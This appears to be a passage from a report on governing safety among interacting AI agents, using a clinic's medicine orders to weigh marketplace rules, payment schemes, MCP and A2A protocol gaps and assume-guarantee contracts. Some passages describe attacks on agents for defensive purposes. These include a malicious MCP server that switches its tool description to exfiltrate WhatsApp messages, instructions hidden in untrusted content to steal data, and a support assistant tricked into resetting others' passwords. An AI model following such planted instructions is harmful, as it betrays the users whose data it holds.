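Suppose a medicines marketplace admits the clinic, the tool company and the three suppliers. Its agreement would define a shared vocabulary. "Strength" would mean the milligrams of active ingredient in one tablet, and "confirmed" would mean the supplier had both received the order and checked the product. The infrastructure would enforce a message format and reject any order that didn't state a strength. The agreement could also require the barcode check, which the clinic's analyst could only recommend.

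Reid and colleagues warn that a message format would not remove interoperability hazards. One company might still enter the strength of a two-tablet dose while another enters the strength of a single tablet, and both numbers would pass the format check.

Joint testing could reveal such a mismatch before it harmed anyone. The agreement would require every member to take part, and the infrastructure would provide a shared test environment. For example, the marketplace could renumber a test catalogue overnight and see which product the sales agent selected the next morning. No member could run this test alone, because it needs the clinic's agent, the tool and the supplier's agent at the same time.

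The agreement would also include a clause for settling disputes. After the mix-up over the renumbered code, each company could say that its agent had acted correctly. The clause would specify in advance which reading counts. If the prescribed strength took priority over the product code, the supplier would have to take the tablets back.

The marketplace could enforce the reserve constraint by collecting stock levels from all three suppliers, without showing them to competitors, and blocking routine orders when 600 packs remained. This would work only if the suppliers sold the antidote nowhere else, or also reported their outside sales.

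There isn't much evidence yet of how such rules work when both sides use agents. One example from Reid and colleagues is Pactum, a company whose agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

### Agent payments

Card networks already run large membership schemes and have started to extend them to agents. A card payment typically involves a buyer, a merchant and a bank for each, and all of them accept the network's rules to take part.

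Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, replaces the card number with a token tied to one agent, a defined range of merchants and a policy on what the user has consented to, as *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) explains. A newer version handles payments between machines. According to Mastercard, every agent in it has a credential, software enforces the spending limits, and settlement is guaranteed. In Reid and colleagues' terms, the tokens and limits belong to the infrastructure layer. Mastercard says on its *Agent Pay for Machines* page that it is still working with partners to "establish common rules," which would belong to the agreement layer.

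The networks also have versions of the other controls. In a Visa program, banks and payment companies test agents' purchases with live cards and real merchants. For disputes, Mastercard introduced a shared record in March 2026 that links the consumer's identity, the instructions to the agent and the outcome of the purchase. All parties can consult the record, which is hard for any of them to alter, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

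The networks have made less progress on who pays when something goes wrong. Card rules distinguish payments the cardholder makes from payments a merchant collects later with the cardholder's earlier permission. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that an agent's purchase fits neither category, because the cardholder may have given the instruction weeks earlier and may never have dealt with the merchant the agent chose.

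In the firm's example, a consumer tells an agent to buy a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at double the price. US rules on electronic transfers protect consumers against payments made by someone without authority. This consumer gave the agent authority, so the protection probably doesn't apply. The clinic could not use this protection, because the rules cover only consumers.

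The networks' own rules leave much of the question open. FBT Gibbons reports that Visa's public rules have explicitly covered agents' transactions since April 2026, while Mastercard's don't mention them and its requirements appear in product programs. *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, from the newsletter TinyFish, adds that Visa requires cardholders to acknowledge responsibility, and that neither network's public dispute guide has a code for agents' mistakes. According to *The Agent With Your Credit Card*, American Express has gone furthest on liability, with terms for agents registered on its network. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* says that, beyond simple fraud, how losses are divided among the merchant, the card's issuer and the agent platform remains largely unresolved. Worldpay processes payments for merchants, so it has an interest in the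 answer.

Suppose the clinic paid for its tablets through such a scheme. The purchasing agent would be the right one, the supplier would be an approved merchant and the price would be within the limit. The payment would go through, and the 10-milligram tablets would leave the warehouse. Mastercard acknowledges that a credential can be valid and still not match what the user intended. If the shared record included the prescribed strength, it might help the clinic get its money back. A card network can limit who spends, how much and where, but it would need some incentive to check medicines as well.

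### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation authorities directly regulate how machines from different makers interact. Airliners carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which alerts the crew to nearby aircraft and gives instructions to climb or descend if a collision is likely. Several companies make the equipment and competing airlines fly it, but all of it must follow one coordination procedure.

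Each TCAS unit calculates the distance to the other aircraft from the round-trip time of a radio message, and it receives the other aircraft's altitude. If a collision is likely, one unit selects a direction, such as up, and transmits it so that the other unit will select the opposite. If both select the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on their identification codes determines which one reverses. The procedure works for any two equipped aircraft, so nobody needs to know in advance which ones will meet. Agents that find each other through published cards would also need rules that work between any two of them.

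A command from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system aboard aircraft, still has to go through a pilot, who may not follow it. On July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided. All 71 people aboard died. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that the planes would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller.

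The two TCAS units had coordinated with each other as intended, but not with the controller, who could not see the instructions TCAS had given either crew. German investigators found that the international rules for TCAS, and the national and company rules based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, later clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise.

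A new authority over agents could create the same kind of conflict. The medicines marketplace might require a sales agent to fulfill every order it has confirmed, while the supplier's own procedures require the agent to hold an order when the clinic reports a possible mistake. Both rules are reasonable, and somebody has to decide which takes priority before an order triggers both.

TCAS is also an easier case than AI agents, which exchange open-ended messages about many kinds of business. The two TCAS units have only a few possible commands, and everyone agrees on what "climb" means. The precedent therefore supports narrow mandates, such as a required field for strength and a fixed order of priority between rules, better than it supports a general rulebook.

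### Objections to a central authority

Agents can easily operate beyond the limits of a body's authority. One response is to apply laws across borders. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out that a company based elsewhere can fall under the Act if people use its system's output in the EU. Another is for governments to cooperate, as they do in aviation. Reid and colleagues note that a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet it is routine because ICAO provides a shared framework. Both responses work best against companies that can be located and have something to lose, and they help less when nobody can identify an agent's owner.

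Members can also leave a private scheme. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, offers a protocol called x402 that lets agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. These payments settle immediately, and the buyer has no right to reverse them. FBT Gibbons concludes that none of the card networks' protections apply to them. The networks can respond by extending their schemes, and Mastercard says its system for machine payments already covers stablecoins.

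Rule-making is also slow. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved changes to the AI Act that simplify compliance and keep the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mainly gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so a supporter of stricter rules might describe the delay differently. Either way, companies are deploying agents before the high-risk requirements start.

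*Engineering a Safer World* accepts that standards can take years and fall behind the technology. Leveson would therefore leave more decisions to lower levels, where information arrives sooner, while higher levels set goals and check the results. For example, a law could prohibit suppliers from dispatching the wrong strength but let the marketplace design the message format and change it when necessary. She warns that the top level must still pay attention. Investigators partly blamed the Milstar loss and two failed Mars missions on a badly managed change from close to looser supervision.

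A central body may also know too little to use its authority well. Leveson states that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. A regulator that depends on incident reports would learn about the renumbered catalogue only after a patient had taken the wrong tablets. The marketplace would see the order immediately, but not what the warehouse put in the box. Still, authority can help a body get better information. A regulator could require the suppliers to report their stock levels every day, whereas the clinic's analyst could only ask for them.

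The hardest objection to answer is that a private body has interests of its own. If the marketplace earns a commission on each sale, it loses money whenever it blocks a routine order to protect the reserve. A network that writes the liability rules can leave the losses with whoever has the least bargaining power. FBT Gibbons expects that antitrust law will eventually have to address whether the companies that control payment infrastructure are exercising market power through the conditions they set.

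The usual remedy is to put a public authority above the private one. Leveson's general diagram of a regulated industry puts legislatures at the top, then regulators, courts, insurers and industry associations, and company management below them. A health ministry could make the marketplace responsible for the 600 packs, inspect its records and fine it for a shortage, without running the marketplace. Combining the two authorities seems more promising than relying on either alone, because the marketplace has the information and the ministry has less reason to prefer sales over safety.

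This approach depends on most of the trade going through a marketplace. If the clinic's agent finds a new supplier through a published agent card and orders from it directly, the ministry can regulate the clinic and the supplier separately, but it has no one to hold responsible for their dealings with each other.

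## Putting the constraints into protocols and shared infrastructure

When the clinic's agent orders directly from a supplier it has just found, no marketplace stands between the two companies, but their agents still share a protocol. The people who write the MCP and A2A protocols are therefore the closest this system has to a common designer, and they may be able to impose some of the constraints that the clinic's analyst could not.

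### The case for the protocol's authors

Maier thought the greatest leverage and the greatest dangers in such systems were both at the interfaces. A rule in the message format applies to every agent that uses the protocol, even if the agent's owner has never heard of the clinic and has no contract with it.

Protocol specifications use "must" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for an option. A "must" has practical force when software at the other end checks it. In A2A version 0.3, for example, an agent could mix a quick reply with progress updates on a longer task, and the standard A2A software tolerated it. The software for version 1.0 treats the same behavior as an error (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), and nobody had to negotiate the change with each company.

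A protocol's omissions also limit everything built on it. Maier gives the example of Internet telephony, which developers could launch without the cooperation of anyone who maintained the underlying protocols. However, they could not guarantee call quality, because those protocols offered no such guarantee. Similarly, a supplier cannot compare tablets with a prescription if no message includes the prescribed strength.

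Maier warned that designers who try to control too much will fail for lack of authority, and that if they control too little they won't have a system. He admired the group behind the MPEG video standards, which specified how to decompress a video and deliberately left compression open, so that any player could read any file while companies still competed on compression. The equivalent for agents would be a protocol that specifies only the few facts the other side relies on, not every safety rule, and leaves each agent's reasoning to its vendor.

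A new protocol rule applies only to agents using a version that includes it. An A2A agent can support both old and new versions, and it must treat a request that doesn't specify a version as version 0.3. Eon, the data company whose assistant uses A2A to reach some of its specialist agents, was still using 0.3 in August 2026, five months after version 1.0 was frozen.

### One order, step by step

Suppose the clinic is placing its first order with a supplier that has just renumbered its catalogue. The purchasing agent starts by looking for the supplier's agent card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every A2A agent to make a card available, usually at a fixed address on its owner's website. The card must include a name, a description, a version, a list of skills and at least one address for requests. A digital signature and the name of the company behind the agent are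 optional.

A signature shows that the card came from the claimed supplier and that nobody has altered it. To make one, the supplier puts the card's contents into a standard order, removes unnecessary spaces and signs the result with a private key. The clinic formats the card the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. The specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card.

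The skills are the supplier's description of what its agent does well. No required field covers other things the agent may do, such as substituting an equivalent product. Ghumare compares the examples on a card to product copy, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. Eon's assistant chooses agents this way, so Eon added a switch that stops the assistant from choosing an agent automatically but still lets users ask for it by name.

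Next, the two sides authenticate each other. A2A requires an encrypted connection in production and recommends that the client check the server's certificate. The supplier must authenticate every request according to its declared requirements, but the card's security fields are optional, so it could declare none. The clinic obtains its credentials outside the protocol, and the supplier decides what an authenticated client may order.

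A2A has no standard place for the identity of the person asking a question. This caused trouble at Eon, where "active customer" can mean different things to different teams. According to an engineer's account published by the Agentic AI Foundation, a question that reaches another agent without the asker's identity gets an answer meant for a generic service account. Eon worked around this by putting the user's identity in a label that A2A uses to group messages into conversations. This works because Eon runs the agents on both sides. Version 1.0 of A2A discourages clients from creating that label themselves unless they understand how the other side will process it, and the clinic would not know this about a new supplier.

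The purchasing agent then asks the tool for a product code through MCP. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each request in the July version must now state the protocol version and what the client can do. The client and server should also identify themselves, but this gives only the software's name, without proof of who runs it.

Some MCP results must include a freshness hint, which tells the client how long it may reuse them. The requirement covers tool lists and documents that a server publishes for reading, but not the answers to tool calls. The tool can therefore return a catalogue code it copied last month, and the reply doesn't have to include the date it was copied. Even a freshness hint might not help, because the tool company would set it without knowing that the supplier had renumbered the catalogue.

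The Model Context Protocol's optional hints about tools would not prevent the mistake either. Its maintainers explain in a March 2026 post that a client should assume a tool without hints may be destructive. But the tool company could truthfully mark its tool "read-only" because it changes no data, and the purchasing agent might then skip a confirmation step and place the wrong order based on the tool's answer.

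The November 2025 specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that developers build their own consent steps and access controls. None of the changes listed for July 2026 enables the protocol to enforce them. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, the new version moves critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

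Once the purchasing agent has the code, it sends its order over A2A. The protocol defines message fields such as an identifier and the sender's role, but the contents can be text, a file, a link or structured data about anything. The purchasing agent could add a field for the prescribed strength, but A2A recommends that software ignore fields it doesn't recognize, so that old and new versions can work together. The supplier's software might therefore drop the strength and use only the code, without telling the clinic.

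Retries are also dangerous. By default, the purchasing agent waits for the task to finish or pause, and the connection can time out if the task is slow. If the agent resends the order, the supplier may use the message identifier to detect the duplicate, but it doesn't have to. A duplicate order for the antidote could take twice as many packs from the reserve. Checking for an existing task before resending would be safer, and version 1.0 added a way to list tasks, according to the second part of the guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*.

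The sales agent responds with a task that moves through defined states. The task can be submitted or in progress, pause for more input or authorization, and end as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The pauses are useful for safety because they let the sales agent ask which strength the pharmacist meant or request human approval before dispatch, though nothing requires it to do either.

If the pharmacist corrects the strength, the purchasing agent can send another message or ask to cancel the task. The sales agent may accept the message. It must try to cancel the task if asked, but the specification does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed. Once the task has ended, the sales agent must refuse both requests.

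Finally, the sales agent marks the task "completed" and returns a confirmation. The specification defines this state as successful completion, but each supplier decides what counts as success, which could be accepting the order, packing it or delivering it. The confirmation does not have to include the strength or the edition of the catalogue the supplier used. The sales agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history.

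Eon had a similar problem with verifying answers. Its assistant might report that tasks had succeeded 41,203 times in a week, but A2A did not carry enough information about where the number came from for a second person to check it. The engineer called this the biggest gap Eon had found. Eon wrote an extension to A2A that sends a "DataContext" envelope with the text of the answer. Despite these problems, the engineer would choose A2A again because customers can add an agent to the assistant without Eon writing new code.

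### Proposed additions

Several proposals would fill these gaps. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need shared technical systems outside the agents, much as web commerce needed secure connections. These systems would attribute actions to particular agents and people, shape how agents interact, and help detect and undo harm.

One proposal is to give each agent a verifiable identity tied to its principal. The clinic would sign a statement that the holder of a certain private key acts on its behalf, and the statement could also name the responsible pharmacist. The purchasing agent would sign each order with that key. The supplier would check the clinic's signature on the statement and the agent's signature on the order. A thief who copied the statement could not sign new orders without the key.

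The protocols already contain parts of this. For example, a signed A2A card identifies the supplier's agent. Under MCP's July version, a client must not reuse a credential from one authorization server (the service that grants access) with another. If an authorization server's response includes the server's name, the client must also check that the name is the one it expects. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes such changes as clarifications of established web practice.

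The US National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed the earlier version in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). It recommends signing individual messages and giving each one an expiry time so that an attacker cannot record a valid message and resend it later.

Agents also need a way to delegate work without handing over all their authority. If the purchasing agent uses a helper agent to place the order, the helper should have the same permissions or fewer, and should not be able to expand them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to do this. The method uses a keyed hash, written H below, which turns a key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work backward from the code to the key.

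The supplier starts with a secret key K and gives the clinic a first code, t₀. The clinic and its agent each add a condition:

- t₀ = H(K, "orders on the clinic's account")
- t₁ = H(t₀, "strength is 5 mg")
- t₂ = H(t₁, "one order, before 6 p.m.")

The clinic gives its agent t₁ and the text of the conditions so far, but keeps t₀. The agent gives the helper t₂ and the full text. The helper can add further conditions by the same method, but it cannot remove the strength condition, because it would need t₀ to build a valid chain without that condition. When the order arrives, the supplier recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with the code it received, and checks that the order meets every condition.

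A token of this kind could carry the strength constraint itself. If the supplier's software cannot verify a condition, it rejects the token, whereas an A2A agent may ignore a field it doesn't recognize. The supplier would still need to look up the product's strength in its current catalogue.

Signed tools address a different threat. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server showed a harmless instruction when the user installed it, then switched to a malicious one after its second use and got the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. If publishers signed their tool descriptions, a client could store the approved version and block any change until somebody had reviewed it. Signing would not catch the clinic's problem, because the tool's description never changed in that case.

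Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In its original design, if the buyer is present, the merchant signs the contents of the shopping cart and the buyer signs to approve them. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the buyer first signs a statement of what the agent may buy and within what limits. Both cases produce a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Like Mastercard's shared record, this record would help the clinic only if it included the prescribed strength.

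Provenance labels would record where a piece of information came from. The tool could label its answer "copied from edition 12 of the supplier's catalogue," and the purchasing agent could pass the label on with the order. A sales agent working from edition 13 would notice the difference and refuse the order. For this to work, the supplier would have to number its editions, and all three companies would have to use the same label format.

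GitHub and OpenAI have drafted trust and sensitivity labels for MCP, partly to prevent data theft. The labels were still under discussion in spring 2026. An agent that can read private data, read untrusted content, and send messages out is vulnerable because an attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content. Each tool may be acceptable by itself. The MCP maintainers conclude that the risk belongs to the whole session rather than any single server, which is close to Leveson's view of safety as an emergent property. With suitable labels, the client could detect when a session combines all three abilities and ask for approval before sending anything.

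These additions contribute different things to the control loop:

| Addition | What it supplies | Effect on the mistaken order |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable identity | A name, and somebody to hold accountable | The supplier sends the wrong tablets to a customer it has correctly identified |
| Narrowing delegation | A limit on commands | The supplier refuses the order if the token includes the strength and its catalogue is correct |
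| Signed tool description | A name, and a warning if the description changes | None, because the description has not changed |
| Signed payment permission | A limit on commands, and a record of what the buyer wanted | The clinic can prove the mistake if the signed record includes the strength |
| Provenance label | Feedback about where information came from | The supplier refuses the order because the code is from an old edition |

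The strength condition and the provenance label are the most useful additions because each includes information that shows the order is wrong. A name is useful mainly after the loss, when the clinic wants to know who was responsible. None of the additions protects the antidote reserve, because still nobody collects the regional total.

### Shared formats and different meanings

A message can follow every rule of the protocol and still mean different things to the sender and the receiver. Eon chooses between MCP and A2A according to which side determines the meaning of the answer. An MCP server returns data for the caller to interpret, whereas an A2A agent interprets the question itself before answering. If the same holds for the clinic, sending an order over A2A leaves its interpretation to the sales agent, which is risky when the order concerns a dose.

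Maier expected that the standards for a particular system of systems would eventually have to define the meaning of its messages as well as their format. A2A allows this through extensions. For example, a medicines extension could adopt the marketplace agreement's definition of "strength" and require the strength in every order. A supplier that supports the extension would list it on its agent card. If the supplier also marked it as required, its sales agent would have to return an error to any client that didn't declare support for it. The supplier could then enforce part of the strength constraint without a marketplace.

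The clinic has less power than the supplier, because only the agent that receives requests can mark an extension as required. If the clinic's purchasing agent asks for a version of the extension that the supplier's sales agent doesn't support, A2A recommends that the sales agent ignore the extension and continue. The purchasing agent would therefore have to read the supplier's agent card first and refuse to order if the card doesn't list the extension. Even if both agents use the extension, the warehouse can still pack the wrong tablets.

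The other objection is that identifying an agent doesn't make it safe. In the clinic example, both agents and the tool could prove their identities and still cause a patient to receive the wrong dose. The MCP maintainers point out that a server can label a tool "read-only" and delete files with it anyway. A signature would identify that server but wouldn't stop the deletion.

Identity is still useful as a basis for other controls. The supplier cannot limit the clinic's agent to certain medicines if it cannot tell that agent from others, and it cannot exclude a dishonest client that keeps returning under new names. Reputation systems depend on identity for the same reason. But an identity scheme alone would leave no one responsible for any of the four constraints from the clinic's hazard analysis.

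### Who governs the protocols

Protocol authors can act as common designers only if somebody gives them that job. In June 2025, Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. On August 17, 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and already hosted MCP.

According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the move to the foundation is supposed to protect the standard from control by one vendor, let the community shape its development, and save users from being locked into one platform. The announcement mentions secure communication but not safety. Security work on the protocols, such as the changes to MCP's authorization rules, mostly concerns attackers and unauthorized access, and the renumbered catalogue involves neither.

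People can propose safety features for MCP through its ordinary process for changes, which starts with a written proposal. The group considering tool labels includes participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Anthropic, and the maintainers have invited wider comment. A hospital pharmacist could explain to them why a product code is not enough, but only if the pharmacist knows about the discussion.

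The maintainers also limit what labels are meant to do by asking whether each proposed label is a hint or a contract. A hint can be useful even if some servers get it wrong. A contract works only if the label is true, and they think that guarantee belongs in the authorization system, the network connection or the software that runs the tools. This is sensible for security, since a protocol cannot force a server to be honest, but it leaves to others part of the job that a common designer would do.

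The foundation could do more for safety without policing anyone. The Internet Engineering Task Force requires every standards document to discuss security. A similar requirement for safety would make anyone proposing a change to A2A or MCP consider what happens when, for example, an agent ignores an unknown field or receives the same order twice. This would bring some hazard analysis to the one part of the system that everybody shares, though it would cover general hazards better than medical ones, which a medicines extension would have to address.

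*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several protocols other than the foundation's for connecting agents or helping them find services, including one launched in summer 2026. An analyst quoted there calls the situation a "land grab." If one protocol imposes a burdensome safety rule, some companies could choose another.

For now, the Agentic AI Foundation advises companies that run MCP servers to enforce permissions somewhere they control, rather than rely on the calling agent to behave well. It cites GitHub, which runs its MCP server in read-only mode for automated workflows and sends any changes through a separate process with its own permissions. A supplier that followed this advice would check the strength of every order itself, whatever the clinic's agent had sent.

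## Guarding each organization's own boundary

The case for local responsibility is that an organization can enforce rules only on the agents, tools and staff it controls, so it should get as much safety as it can from those and depend as little as possible on anyone else. A supplier, for example, can check the strength of every order without anyone's permission. The clinic can't install a check in a supplier's warehouse, but it can stop its own purchasing agent from placing an order that doesn't state a strength, and its pharmacist can open every parcel.

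### Treating every counterparty as untrusted

Reid and colleagues advise organizations in open environments to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. A good record is weak evidence of good intent, because a hostile agent can build one. Language models are also easy to deceive. In a test based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing the deceiver won 70% of games.

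One control is to give an agent a narrow scope. The clinic's purchasing agent could look up products and place or cancel orders, but it would have no access to patient records or email. The limit has to cover all of an organization's agents together, since two agents with individually harmless tools may be able to do harm jointly.

An organization can also protect itself by limiting which inputs its tools accept from an agent. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, describes a support assistant at Meta that would send a password reset for any account to whatever email address the user supplied. Hylak infers that the assistant's tool took both an account and an address as inputs. If the software had looked up the account itself, nobody could have persuaded the assistant to reset someone else's password. Similarly, the clinic's ordering tool should fill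 in the clinic's account and delivery address rather than take them from the agent.

Exposure limits restrict what an organization can lose to a counterparty it doesn't know. Reid and colleagues suggest a written policy on which counterparties an agent may deal with, how much it may risk, what proof it needs and when it must withdraw. The clinic might allow one small order from a new supplier, and no more until a pharmacist has inspected the delivery.

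Rate limits cap how often an agent acts, how often it calls tools and how much it spends in total. Like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange, they limit the damage from faults that nobody foresaw. The thresholds are hard to choose because a cap low enough to stop a runaway agent quickly may also stop a pharmacist who is stocking up for flu season.

The agent should also treat a tool's output as data, not as instructions. If the catalogue tool returns a product code followed by a request to forward the clinic's order history, the clinic's software should keep the code and remove or quarantine the request. This protects the clinic against an attacker who hides instructions in the reply, but not against an outdated code, which looks the same as a current one.

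An organization can test these limits by having testers play a hostile supplier and try to trick the purchasing agent. Testers can also take the place of the agent's language model and try to break out of its restrictions, which shows what an attacker could do after taking control of the model.

### The cost in usefulness

An agent under such limits is much less of a general assistant. Reid and colleagues think the approach suits simple tasks that need slightly more flexibility than ordinary software offers, such as helping customers choose from a catalogue or extracting data from claim forms. The clinic's agent could reorder tablets, but it could not arrange an unusual substitute during a shortage.

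Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy in exchange for guarantees. They argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because nobody can state precisely what such an agent must never do. Their calendar agent worked under rules that a separate program would enforce. The rules require the user's confirmation only in doubtful cases, because people who get too many requests stop reading them. The researchers would not use an agent for some high-stakes work.

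Hylak thinks that hard limits won't scale because they will produce so many permission requests that people turn the limits off. Limits on tools may also be too coarse once agents talk to each other. For example, a roommate's agent should be able to ask whether Hylak has bought dish soap recently, but not what Hylak's most embarrassing purchase was. Answering either question requires the same tool, which lists past orders. Hylak therefore expects security to depend increasingly on the model's judgment, including its understanding of social conventions.

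That objection is convincing for personal agents, whose work is mostly conversation, but weaker for an order of tablets, which a few fields can describe completely. A program can compare "5 mg" with "10 mg" without social judgment, and it gets the same result however persuasive the other agent is. Hylak also expects several specialized agents to be safer than one agent with access to everything, which supports narrow scope.

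### Promises with conditions

Another problem with complete distrust is that most useful promises depend on something outside the organization. A supplier cannot promise the right strength if the order doesn't state one. Engineers write such promises as assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component will do if its surroundings meet specified conditions.

Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give the definitions in terms of behaviors, where one behavior is a complete history of what happens. A contract is a pair (A, G). A is the set of behaviors in which the assumption holds, and G is the set in which the component keeps its guarantee. If M is the set of behaviors the component can produce, the component satisfies the contract when

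M ∩ A ⊆ G

A component satisfies its contract if every one of its behaviors that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. If the surroundings break the assumption, the component does not have to meet the guarantee. One contract is stronger than another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. Treating counterparties as untrusted therefore means assuming as little about them as possible.

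Two contracts combine into one for the joint system:

(A₁, G₁) ∥ (A₂, G₂) = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)

Here ¬ means "every behavior not in the set," and the formula requires each guarantee to include all behaviors outside its own assumption. The joint system provides both components' guarantees. It needs both assumptions to hold, except where one component's guarantee already provides what the other assumes. For example, if a supplier assumes that orders state a strength and the clinic guarantees that they do, no outside party has to ensure that orders state one.

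A related operation takes a requirement for the whole system and a contract for one part, and calculates the contract that the remaining part must satisfy. The clinic's analyst could use it to work out exactly what to ask of the supplier. Incer and colleagues have in mind a company that specifies the whole product, then assigns part of it to an outside manufacturer. The mathematics also works without such a company, but then nobody is responsible for assigning the parts.

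### When promises can rely on each other

Suppose each of two organizations keeps its promise only as long as the other does. Concluding from this that both promises hold is sometimes valid and sometimes circular. Abadi and Lamport (1995) show the difference in *Conjoining Specifications* with two small programs. Each program controls one number, which starts at 0, and repeatedly copies the other program's number into its own.

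Suppose two programs each copy the other's number, and both numbers start at 0. If each program's contract requires its number to stay at 0 as long as the other's does, both numbers will always be 0, because whichever program changed its number first would violate its contract before the other had. Now suppose each contract instead requires the program's number to eventually be 1 if the other's eventually is. Both programs satisfy their contracts, because each would copy a 1 if the other's number became 1. But both numbers stay at 0 forever, and neither program fails at any point.

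Two parties can therefore soundly rely on each other's promises if each promise is a safety property and each party keeps its own promise until after the other has broken theirs. In computer science, a safety property is one that can be broken only at a definite moment, even when no harm is involved. Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition*, add that the two promises must restrict different parties. If both promises concern the same action, each party can blame the other when that action goes wrong.

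The rule "never dispatch the wrong strength" meets these conditions, but "deliver eventually" does not. If the supplier ships only after the clinic pays, and the clinic pays only after the supplier ships, both can follow their rules while the patient waits indefinitely. A shared deadline would not help, because both could wait until it passed, so one of them has to promise to act first.

Relying on promises can also recover some of the usefulness lost to distrust. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. An agent that has to be safe whatever the other does must always choose 0. If the best result comes from the first agent choosing 1 and the second choosing 0, they never reach it. Once the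 second agent has promised to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

Adalat and colleagues let the agents rely on each other's promises in a circle, and ensure that this circular reasoning is sound by checking all the promises together. But their agents share one goal, so it doesn't matter which of them gives up the 1. If two competing suppliers could each sell the last pack, each would want the other to promise to give up the sale.

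### Splitting the strength constraint

The medicine-strength constraint divides well between the clinic and the supplier:

| Party | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | The pharmacist has entered the prescription correctly | Every order states the prescribed strength, in milligrams per tablet |
| Supplier | The barcode on each packet gives the true strength | No packet leaves unless its strength matches the one in the order; an order that states no strength waits |

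If both guarantees hold, the dispatched strength matches the order, and the order matches the prescription. The only remaining assumptions are that the pharmacist and the barcodes are right. The supplier doesn't have to trust the clinic's agent, because the supplier puts any order without a strength on hold.

The product code no longer appears in the combined promise. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes composing contracts in general as eliminating the internal variables that connect the components. The tool company therefore doesn't need a contract about strength. If its tool returns the old code for what are now 10-milligram tablets, the supplier's scanner reads 10 milligrams where the order specifies 5, and the packet stays in the warehouse, which delays the medicine but prevents the wrong strength from being delivered.

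To handle corrections, the clinic would also need to promise to send any change immediately, and the supplier to compare each packet with the latest strength it had received. A correction could still arrive just after dispatch, so the clinic also needs a check that relies on nobody else. It needs to open the parcel and check the contents before putting anything on the shelves.

The contracts work partly because neither guarantee depends on a language model. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), nobody has a general method for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents, and writing contracts for models whose output can vary between runs is an open challenge. In the example, an ordinary program copies the strength from the prescription into the order, and another compares two numbers before dispatch. The models can make mistakes in the rest of the work without sending out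 the wrong tablets.

The supplier still has to accept its half, and the clinic can't force it to. But the clinic can set its own agent to order medicines only from suppliers that have accepted.

### Certificates that machines check when they meet

The clinic's agent may find a new supplier while it is running, when no engineer is available to compare the two companies' contracts. Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for a similar problem with machines. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts*, experts assess each system separately, in largely the usual way, and give it a certificate with conditions. When two systems meet, they compare certificates to check whether they can work together safely, and in which configuration.

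In farming, for example, a baler collects cut hay and presses it into bales, and a modern one can control the steering and speed of the tractor that pulls it. The two machines often come from different manufacturers, each of which has assessed its own product. There are too many possible pairs for anyone to certify them all in advance.

The baler's certificate contains several guarantees, ranked from most to least demanding. The highest might allow fully automatic baling anywhere, a middle one might allow it only away from houses, and the lowest might rule out automatic steering and starting from a standstill. Each guarantee has conditions, joined by "and" and "or." Some are requirements for the other machine, such as a sufficiently reliable guarantee that the tractor won't accelerate by itself. Others are yes-or-no checks of the current situation, such as whether the machines are far enough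 from a residential area.

The check starts with the machines that make no demands on others, then moves to the machines that depend on them. The tractor determines which guarantees it can give. The baler compares these with its own demands and selects the best guarantee whose conditions all hold. If a sensor fails during the work, the baler can move to a lower guarantee.

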